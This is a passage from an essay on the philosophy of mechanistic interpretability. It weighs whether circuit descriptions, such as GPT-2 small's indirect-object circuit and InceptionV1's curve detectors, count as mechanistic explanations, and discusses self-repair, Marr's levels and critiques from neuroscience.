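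### Whether networks blur algorithm and implementation

Ku and colleagues write that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so explanations of them may cross the two levels. They also write that McClelland and colleagues (2010), who favour neural networks as models of human thought, claim that many aspects of behaviour may have no functional explanation. This second claim challenges Marr's computational level.

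There is good reason to suspect that the algorithmic and implementation levels blur together in a neural network. A programmer can read a conventional program without examining the processor that runs it. But a network's weights both hold what it has learned and connect its parts, so changing a weight changes the parts and may also change the procedure.

The procedure and its implementation are distinct levels, because a researcher can easily change the weights and keep the procedure. An induction head, for example, finds its match by taking the dot product of a query with each key. If the query is (1, 0) and a key is (3, 4), their score is 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−4, 3), and the score is still 0 × (−4) + 1 × 3 = 3. A researcher could rewrite the head's weights so that all its queries and keys were rotated this way. Some of the activations would also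 change, but the head would attend to the same positions to the same degree.

The altered one-layer transformers that Olsson and colleagues built are a less artificial example, because their blended keys performed the function of a previous-token head. The matching step is the same as in an ordinary model, but different components prepare its inputs.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) distinguishes levels from formalisms, the kinds of notation or model researchers use to state a theory. A theory's formalism need not determine its level. For example, symbolic rules may correctly describe the problem people solve even if their brains only approximate those rules with something more like a neural network. Similarly, a circuit diagram of attention heads can describe more than implementation, even though it uses the vocabulary of networks.

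The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Researchers have to infer the procedure from the same weights and activations that implement it, with no program text to check against. Some behaviours may also have no procedure simpler than the forward pass, which would then be the only algorithm at the algorithmic level. Marr's definitions allow this, so researchers must test for each behaviour whether a simpler description predicts what the network does.

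### Separating what "level" runs together

Some of these disputes arise because "level" can refer to a type of question, a size or a stage in a model's history. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, classifies explanations along four separate axes: level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization. It uses them to map research on in-context learning and on *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later in training begins to get new ones right.

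Level of organization is the size of the unit an explanation is about, such as a neuron, a head, a circuit or a whole model. Distinguishing it from the mode of analysis avoids confusing small parts with Marr's lowest level, but doesn't settle which size of unit to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. It recommends treating the chosen unit as a hypothesis and testing it against evidence from adjacent levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers excluded the neurons that responded selectively on their own and could still read the details of a task from the combined activity of the rest. Looking only for selective neurons would have missed this. Davies and Khakzar similarly warn that analysing only a transformer's attention heads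 will miss anything the MLPs do. Williams and colleagues add that no single level of description is uniquely mechanistic.

A question about a model can concern its history or its present operation. Someone who asks why a model copies text may want to know how its induction heads formed during training, or how it arrives at the next token now. Hamrick and Mohamed's learning algorithm is relevant to the first question and Davies and Khakzar's algorithmic interpretation to the second, so the two analyses are not competing answers.

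The last axis, scope of generalization, is how widely an explanation applies. A trace covers one input, a circuit description usually covers one model, and the claim that attention-only transformers need two layers to form an induction head covers a class of models. Earlier studies had disagreed over whether different networks learn to add in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparing models without distinguishing levels of abstraction, since networks with different circuits could share a more abstract solution. The paper uses Marr's levels only in hindsight, to make sense of the disagreement, so it doesn't show that they would have prevented it.

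Whether chips or weights should count as the implementation depends on which system we want to explain, so the four axes don't determine the answer. For a question about circuits, the trained network is the best choice, because researchers find circuits there. From here on, *implementation* means the trained weights, units and connections, and *algorithm* means the operations they carry out under an interpretation of what the activations represent. The computational level still covers both what the network computes and why.

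Under this assignment, a circuit can belong to both of the lower levels. In an induction circuit, the weights of the two heads and the connection between them are the implementation, and the copying procedure they carry out is the algorithm. A study that only identifies the heads and measures the effect of removing them stays at the implementational level, however precisely it locates them.

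## Mechanistic explanation, and whether a circuit description is one

Finding the attention heads that matter to a behaviour only begins to explain it. Philosophers of neuroscience have worked out in some detail what a researcher must add before a description of parts explains what the whole does, and some philosophers now argue that the best circuit descriptions meet this standard. A good test case is the circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses to choose between two names. The model is tiny by current standards, but few circuits have been studied as closely.

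### Parts, activities and organisation

These philosophers are usually called the *new mechanists*. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative*, use the terms parts and operations instead, and add that a mechanism performs a function. Both definitions require more than a list of parts. Under both, a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, so we can't say what belongs to it until we have specified that phenomenon.

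A surgeon who damages a heart valve and sees the heart pump less strongly has learned that the valve matters. To explain how the heart pumps blood, we also need to know that the valve stops blood from flowing back, and that it closes as the chamber beyond it contracts. The valve has parts of its own, and we could continue down to cells and molecules. Machamer and colleagues hold that explanations stop at whatever parts a field treats as unproblematic. In research on circuits, these are often attention heads.

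This kind of explanation is *constitutive*, because it explains what a system does by what its parts are doing at the time. A *causal-historical* explanation cites earlier events, such as the development of the heart in the embryo.

A part's activity is a component of what the whole does, so we can't pick out the relevant parts just by looking for earlier causes. In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver (2007) proposed a test called *mutual manipulability*. A part's activity is relevant to a system's behaviour if changing the activity changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the activity. For example, damage to certain brain regions impairs memory, and asking someone to remember something changes the activity in those regions. The second half of the test excludes background conditions such as the heartbeat. Stopping the heart also stops remembering, but remembering a word has little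 effect on the heart.

### From a description to a mechanism

Scientists usually describe a mechanism with a model, such as a diagram or a set of equations. A model can predict a behaviour well without describing what produces it. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, therefore required that the variables in the model correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. An equation that gives eye position as the integral of velocity meets this requirement only if its terms correspond to something in the brainstem circuit. When researchers explain a neural network, their circuit description is the model and the trained network is the mechanism.

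A mechanistic explanation can omit details. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) argued that biologists often explain a system by describing only the pattern of connections between its parts, without saying what the parts are made of. The double-negative feedback loop is one such pattern.

Cao and Yamins loosened the mapping further in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, where they asked whether artificial networks can explain brains. They allowed the description to be abstract, but required it to be detailed enough to run and produce the behaviour from an input. Researchers must also match the model to a brain by the same principles they use to match one brain to another. No two people have the same neurons in the same places, so neuroscientists already accept correspondences between larger patterns of activity. On this view, a part can be as abstract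 as a direction in a space of activations.

Machamer and colleagues distinguished a mechanism *schema*, an abstract description that leaves out detail on purpose and could be filled in with known parts, from a mechanism *sketch*, which has gaps that nobody can yet fill. A sketch may still be useful because it shows where to look next, but its gaps are easy to overlook when a word such as "processes" or "detects" covers them.

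### The case that circuits qualify

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a capacity into simpler functions (*decomposition*) and assign those functions to parts of the system (*localization*). Sometimes they can also try to rebuild the system from what they have learned (*recomposition*).

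One example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and his colleagues generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, and sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but one sentence can describe how it works: detectors for small striped patches combine into detectors for lines and rough curves, which combine into detectors for curves.

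Olah and his colleagues used artificial curves to test whether the neurons were responding only to a few particular curved objects, and found that they responded to the curves regardless of colour or fill. One member of the team then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the account of the circuit, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. This reconstruction is the strongest evidence for the account, because it would probably have failed if the account had left out something essential. It also meets Cao and Yamins's condition that a description should run.

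Kästner and Crook want such research to show how an AI system works as a whole, which they think is necessary for predicting its behaviour in new situations. They point to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict. But a curve circuit in the early layers of one network accounts for only a small part of that system. Kästner and Crook respond to the worry that large models are too complex for this approach by saying that researchers look for recurring patterns and needn't examine every parameter. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that enough such patterns exist.

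Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also recommends decomposition, localization and recomposition, and considers whether a neural network is a mechanism. A strict mechanist could object that a network is a mathematical object that many machines could run, whereas a complete mechanistic explanation describes physical parts. Rabiza replies that a description of a network is a mechanism sketch, which leaves out the hardware. He adds that philosophers already recognise functional mechanisms, in which we identify parts by what they do in a computation. For example, an abstract Turing machine has a tape and a device that reads and writes on it, and their organised activity explains what the machine computes.

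The second reply is better. If we call every account of a network a sketch because it omits the chips the network runs on, we lose the difference between an account that omits only the chips and one that also fails to specify what half the layers do. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, the first could be a schema, while the second is a sketch.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be about the network itself, not the larger software system around it. The explanation must also refer to things that really exist in the network, be falsifiable, and trace a causal chain from input to output without unexplained gaps. They call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

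This definition of mechanistic explanation excludes explanations by purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood. It therefore leaves out much of Marr's computational level, in particular the reasons why a function suits its environment. A description could meet every condition in the definition and still not explain why, for example, copying is a good way to predict text.

Many studies fall well short of these standards. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often treat finding a component with a causal effect as a mechanistic explanation, locating a neuron without specifying its operation, or mapping a circuit without breaking it down into a sequence of parts and activities. Others may then guess the missing details wrongly. For instance, researchers had traced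 factual knowledge in a GPT model to MLPs in its middle layers. A later study found that this didn't imply, as it had seemed to, that those layers were the ones to change when editing a fact.

Vilas and colleagues see the same problem in neuroscience. Scientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood what each part contributed much better after someone proposed the steps of the computation. The study of GPT-2 small is one of the few studies of language models that Vilas and colleagues praise for a proper decomposition.

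### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one. The difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

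One could get the right answer by listing the names in the sentence, striking out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. To find out whether the model does something similar, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, a more selective form of patching. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along routes that reached the final scores without passing through another head. If the logit difference fell, the head had been directly supporting "Mary".

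Three heads in the later layers supported the right name strongly, and two opposed it. Wang and colleagues then found four earlier heads that affected the queries of those three, and continued in this way towards the input. The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class of heads | Where they attend in the example | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From "went" to the first "John" | Write a trace of "John" at the next position |
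| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (four heads) | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover (three heads) | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of the name they attend to |
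| Negative name-mover (two heads) | From the final "to" to names | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover (eight heads) | Varies from head to head | Take over when the name-movers are missing |

For several classes, Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do. To check that the name-mover heads copy names, they computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The two negative heads scored 98 per cent on the equivalent test for suppressing a name.

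Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-inhibition heads signal to the name-movers which name to avoid or which position to avoid. They built sentences that separated these two signals and found that both matter, but position matters more. They then patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position signal produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8 per cent of that drop. These early heads therefore seem to pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence rather than a copy of the name.

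The result is surprising for the induction heads, which elsewhere copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here they would copy "went", which is useless as an answer. Someone who identified the heads and labelled them by their usual function would have got their contribution wrong.

### How far the description fits

Mechanists first require a clear statement of the phenomenon, which only the study of behaviour can supply, so behavioural experiments are part of the search for mechanisms. Reports differ even on how well GPT-2 small performs the task. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the other in 99.3 per cent of sentences, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. The prompts may have differed, but so may the standard of success, since the right name can be more probable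 than the other name and still less probable than some third word. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the right name had an average probability of 49 per cent.

Their interventions reflect this choice of phenomenon. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps information common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. So the circuit explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicts a name.

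Vilas and colleagues also warn against inferring a capacity from a behaviour, because different capacities can produce the same behaviour. A model would choose "Mary" if it understood who receives the drink, but also if it only avoided repeated names. The circuit suggests that the model only avoids repeated names. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a second mention of Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding an extra "John" instead lowered the figure to 0.4 per cent, so the longer text did not cause the increase.

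This is good evidence for the account, because it predicts errors on sentences unlike those used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand how the model processes them. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a repetition that the original sentences never contain, and the three-step procedure gives no answer when both names occur twice.

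The procedure also fails Kaplan and Craver's demand in places. Wang and colleagues match its three steps to the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads. But the duplicate-token heads detect repeated tokens of any kind, and no class of heads compiles a list of names. The negative name-movers have a large effect on the output but no counterpart in the procedure. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so limit the penalty for mistakes. The description of the heads meets the demand much better, because its parts are real components and Wang and colleagues tested many of the links between them with path patching.

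The account still has gaps. Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on the MLPs within the circuit. Removing any one MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. By Machamer and colleagues' definitions, the account is a mechanism sketch, though an unusually detailed one. It doesn't yet give the unbroken causal chain that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want.

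Wang and colleagues tested how well the circuit performs on its own by knocking out every head outside it. The remaining heads produced 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. This figure measures only behavioural faithfulness, and a less complete circuit can score better on that measure. In the same paper, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit was off by 0.46.

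Their stricter test was *completeness*. If a circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, then removing some of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole model equally:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

F is the average logit difference, and K is any set of heads from the circuit. The score was small when K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and made no obvious sense. Vilas and colleagues recommend tests that would probably expose a wrong account, and the circuit failed such a test.

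Wang and colleagues ran the original network with most of its heads held at their averages, rather than rebuilding the circuit by hand as Olah's team did with the curve detectors. This is weaker evidence that the description is complete, because the original weights may still compute something that the description doesn't mention.

### When other heads make up for the loss

The circuit easily passes one half of the mutual manipulability test, because changing which name repeats in the sentence changes what the heads attend to. But changing a name also alters activations throughout the later layers, including many that play no part in the choice, so this half of the test rules out very little in a neural network. The test therefore depends mostly on the other half, which requires that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole.

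Wang and colleagues tried this on the most important class of heads. When they knocked out all three name-movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then repeated the path patching and found other heads supporting the right name, and they called the eight strongest "backup name-movers". Before the knockout, four of these had resembled ordinary name-movers, and the other four had behaved in various other ways. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with their own prompts. Removing the three heads reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29.

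The name-movers write the answer, yet a naive reading of Craver's test would barely count them as part of the mechanism. Biology has many similar cases. A person who loses one kidney usually stays healthy because the other compensates, but this doesn't mean the lost kidney had not been filtering blood.

The phenomenon occurs in more than one circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model and found that other layers compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, called *self-repair*, for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the repair was imperfect, so the output still changed a little. A simple ablation will therefore underestimate a head's contribution more often than miss it entirely.

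Wang and colleagues suggested a causal-historical explanation of self-repair. The training method *dropout* switches off units at random, so a network may learn not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

One way to deal with self-repair is to stop the rest of the network from responding. Path patching does this in part, since it measures a head's direct effect before other heads can react, and that is how the name-movers came to light. Another is to remove heads in combination. Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues turned this observation into a method for finding backups, which scores each head by a difference:

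growth = effect of removing the head after the name-movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A head scores zero if it never matters or matters equally in both conditions, while a backup scores high. If we pick one of the documented backups and one other head at random, the backup has the higher score 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67 per cent. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to disturb the model about as much, did not reveal the backups, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name-movers.

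Gong and colleagues also fixed the documented backups at their original outputs after removing the name-movers. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response helps to preserve the behaviour. The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

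Researchers disagree about what the compensating heads are doing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this circuit to the two negative name-movers. Unlike the backup heads, these heads suppress a name that the model is already about to predict. Without the name-movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the right name recovers part of its score.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that most compensation is of this passive kind. They describe the contribution of a downstream component as:

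contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from the upstream component, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. The constants *own* and γ belong to the downstream component. Suppose *own* is 1 and γ is −3. The component then contributes −2 in the intact model, which counts against the right answer, and +1 when an ablation removes the signal. It follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like compensation for the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a *counterweight*.

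If a component switched on only after damage, its response would stay flat at first and then jump. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps while four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The result is new, and most of the evidence comes from a single task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". But Gong and colleagues' measurements are compatible with it. The backups as a group contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation and 1.68 after it, and their contribution rose gradually as more name-movers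 were removed.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, an ablation removes what the component contributed and also lets whatever was counteracting that contribution act unopposed. The drop in performance, even a large one, then does not measure what the component does.

Mutual manipulability can survive these findings, but only in a weaker form. We can require that removing a part changes the behaviour under some condition, such as when certain other parts are missing or held fixed, rather than in the intact system. Wang and colleagues used a test like this to check that their circuit had no superfluous heads. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make it matter, and every head then accounted for at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. This test may be too lenient, because almost any component might matter in a sufficiently damaged network. Comparisons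 such as Gong and colleagues' removal of other sets of heads help guard against that.

Whether the backup heads belong to the mechanism also depends on the phenomenon being explained. A head that contributed nothing in the intact model would not help explain how that model chooses "Mary", but it would be essential to explaining why the model still chooses "Mary" after losing its name-movers. Removing an unwanted behaviour from a model requires the second kind of explanation too, because other heads may take over when the heads that now produce the behaviour are ablated.

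## The argument that circuits only catalogue implementation

A circuit description with gaps might become a full explanation once researchers fill the gaps. Some critics doubt this. They think that a complete list of a network's parts, with the effect of each, would still leave its capacities unexplained. One can state their case in three premises:

1. To explain a cognitive capacity, one has to say what the system computes and why.
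2. A circuit description gives the parts of a network and the effects of interfering with them, and nothing else.
3. Nobody can work out what a system computes, or why, from its parts and their effects alone.

So circuit descriptions alone do not explain cognitive capacities.

"Why" here means what it did for Marr, the reason a function suits its task and environment. For an induction head, the "what" might be that it favours the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and the "why" might be that phrases recur in ordinary text. Most of the support for the premises comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long debated how much they can learn by recording from cells and damaging them.

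### Feathers, filler verbs and owls

Later in *Vision*, Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. He wrote that "aerodynamics provides the context in which to properly understand feathers." For example, the vane of a flight feather is narrower on its leading side, and explaining why requires knowing how air moves past a wing. He also thought it useless to try to understand the fast Fourier transform by studying the transistors of the computer that runs it.

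Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, used Marr's remark to criticise the newer methods of their own field. Neuroscientists can now switch chosen cells on or off and show that a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues accept such results but deny that knowing how to change a behaviour amounts to understanding it. They complain that researchers often restate the result as if it were an explanation, using a *filler verb* such as "underlies", "mediates" or "plays a role in", which adds nothing to what the experiment had already shown.

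One of their examples is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Patients move slowly because they have lost cells that supply dopamine, and medication that raises dopamine partly restores their speed for a time. This is good causal knowledge, but it doesn't explain why a shortage of dopamine makes people slow. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that they have lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast because they weigh effort and accuracy differently. Researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of the animals' movements. Suppressing those cells made the movements less vigorous.

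The theory of how barn owls locate sounds came long before the circuit was found. An owl can locate a sound in the dark because the sound reaches the nearer ear first. In 1948 Jeffress proposed how this time difference could be turned into a direction. Suppose a sound from the right reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left. If the nerve path from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer, the two signals arrive together at a neuron that fires only when they coincide. In a row of such neurons, each with a different delay, the position of the neuron that fires indicates the sound's direction. Anatomists and physiologists later found much of this arrangement in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recordings and anatomy would have revealed it without Jeffress's idea.

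Gerbils also use the difference in arrival times, but with a different algorithm and different circuitry. Knowing the problem therefore isn't enough to determine the algorithm, and someone has to examine each animal's brain. The owl's circuit did show which algorithm it uses, because the circuit's layout fits Jeffress's procedure and not the alternatives.

These histories show that a theory of the task can make the parts much easier to interpret, but they are weaker evidence that such a theory is necessary. Elhage and colleagues found the induction head by reverse-engineering small transformers, and much of the work on what the head is for came afterwards.

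### The microprocessor experiment

In neuroscience it is hard to test whether a method leads to understanding, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the field's methods to something people already understand, the MOS 6502, a chip from the era of the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulator that tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and ran each on the simulator for ten seconds with nobody playing.

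They also specified that a good method should lead towards the account of the chip that engineering students learn. In that account, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording took each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and forced its input high, so that it stayed switched on. They called this a lesion, although the term suggests removing the transistor. They counted a game as surviving the lesion if the chip still drew the first frame.

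| Games that failed to draw a frame | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which work the same way whatever game is running. A fault may stop only one game because the games use different instructions and different numbers while they start up. For example, a broken transistor that spoils the carry between two binary digits harms only a program that produces that carry. A neuroscientist might label some of these *Donkey Kong* transistors and others *Space Invaders* transistors, but Jonas and Kording call such a finding grossly misleading.

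The counts also depended on the type of damage and the test. A transistor stuck on may disturb its neighbours in ways a missing one would not. The test ended at the first frame, so some of the 1,565 apparently idle transistors may be essential a minute into the game. Similarly, the effects researchers measure in a neural network depend on whether they set a head's output to zero or to its average, and on which prompts they use.

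The other methods also found real structure without leading to the engineers' account. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of them directly set it. Another method tested whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal for reading or writing memory. Those signals matter, but identifying them reveals little about how the chip executes an instruction.

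Krakauer and colleagues take the study to show empirically that intervening on a system differs from understanding it. They add that ten seconds of a game starting up hardly counts as behaviour, and that even a full recording of a person playing would not help without a hypothesis about what the chip has to do. They suggest that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would begin with the game itself, studying how things move on the screen, how the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick.

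The suggestion doesn't fit the example well. Studying *Donkey Kong* would reveal a good deal about the *Donkey Kong* program, but the engineers' diagram describes a processor that runs any program, and no single game reveals that processor's design. The games were stored outside the chip, so none of the chip's transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

A trained network differs from a microprocessor because its weights store what it has learned as well as connecting its parts. Researchers have found attention heads that specialise in copying, for example. The microprocessor study is still a fair warning about ablating components one at a time and naming them after the tasks that fail, since it used the same procedure. But it doesn't show that this procedure must fail on a system whose parts did specialise.

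Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip with their current approaches, not that they could never understand it. They also listed what would have helped. If they had controlled exactly which code was running, the lesions would have been much more informative. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. Methods that search for hierarchical structure or compare several chips might also have worked.

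### Understanding the recipe instead of the network

Kording later applied the argument to neural networks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. People who build such networks understand the code and can teach it to students. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how a trained network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for the moment, we understand a network best through its objective, architecture and learning rule.

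Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network that performs as well as people do could be compressed into a short description that still works. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go equally well, and after the first few rules there are always many more that would improve one's play. Recognising things in the world is probably more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and no general principle would let anyone deduce this. A network that matches people must store a great many such facts. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, even the smallest image classifiers that engineers could readily make by compression had about 100,000 adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

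The training recipe is also more useful in practice, because it lets someone change the task, the data or the design, whereas someone with only the trained weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

But a recipe of objective, architecture and learning rule leaves out the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether a description of how vision works would have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data can't be compressed, and hope instead to understand how learning turns data into computation. This is a reasonable aim for a science of learning, but achieving it wouldn't show what a particular network has learned. In the story of the tank network, the recipe would have been the same whether the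 network learned to detect enemy tanks or cloudy skies.

The compression argument is also about the whole network, whereas circuit researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. A model can hold millions of unrelated facts and still use a short rule to copy repeated phrases. The number of weights also doesn't show how long an explanation has to be, since one sentence could describe the whole curve circuit in InceptionV1.

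Lillicrap and Kording proposed a demanding test for such descriptions, which is whether people can use them to write a powerful network directly, without training it. A member of Olah's team did this for one small piece of a network by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand, but nobody could do it for a whole language model. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, so their claim is about which kind of understanding is available now and does not prove premise 3.

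### The case against working from the bottom up

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a similar worry about AI research in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, whose many weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part displays. In their view, researchers have no more reason to start with neurons and circuits than meteorologists have to start with molecules. They also argue that if a paragraph could capture what an advanced model with terabytes of weights does, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place.

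They also worry about what a short explanation omits. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the cases where a model does harm. For example, the three-step procedure for the indirect-object task gives no answer when both names occur twice.

They also cite the field's record, which they judge harshly. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found components that seemed to take part in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for it less well. DeepMind later gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a small number of active features. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline in a test of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

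Hendrycks and Hiscott say that none of the field's findings has stood the test of time. This is too strong, because the induction heads described in 2021 were still guiding experiments on newer models in 2025, although those experiments complicated the original account. The criticism is fairer if it concerns usefulness for safety, since a finding can hold up scientifically without helping anyone detect a harmful request.

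As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott defend *representation engineering*, a top-down approach in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. They report having used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism that motivates the proposal, because a mechanist doesn't have to treat the smallest parts as the most important or the most real.

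The three premises also apply to representation engineering. Strengthening a pattern and watching the model become more honest shows that the intervention has an effect, but not what the model computes with the pattern. Krakauer and colleagues likewise argued that neuroscientists made no conceptual advance by moving from recording single neurons to recording large groups without a theory of the behaviour.

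### Functional analyses as sketches of mechanisms

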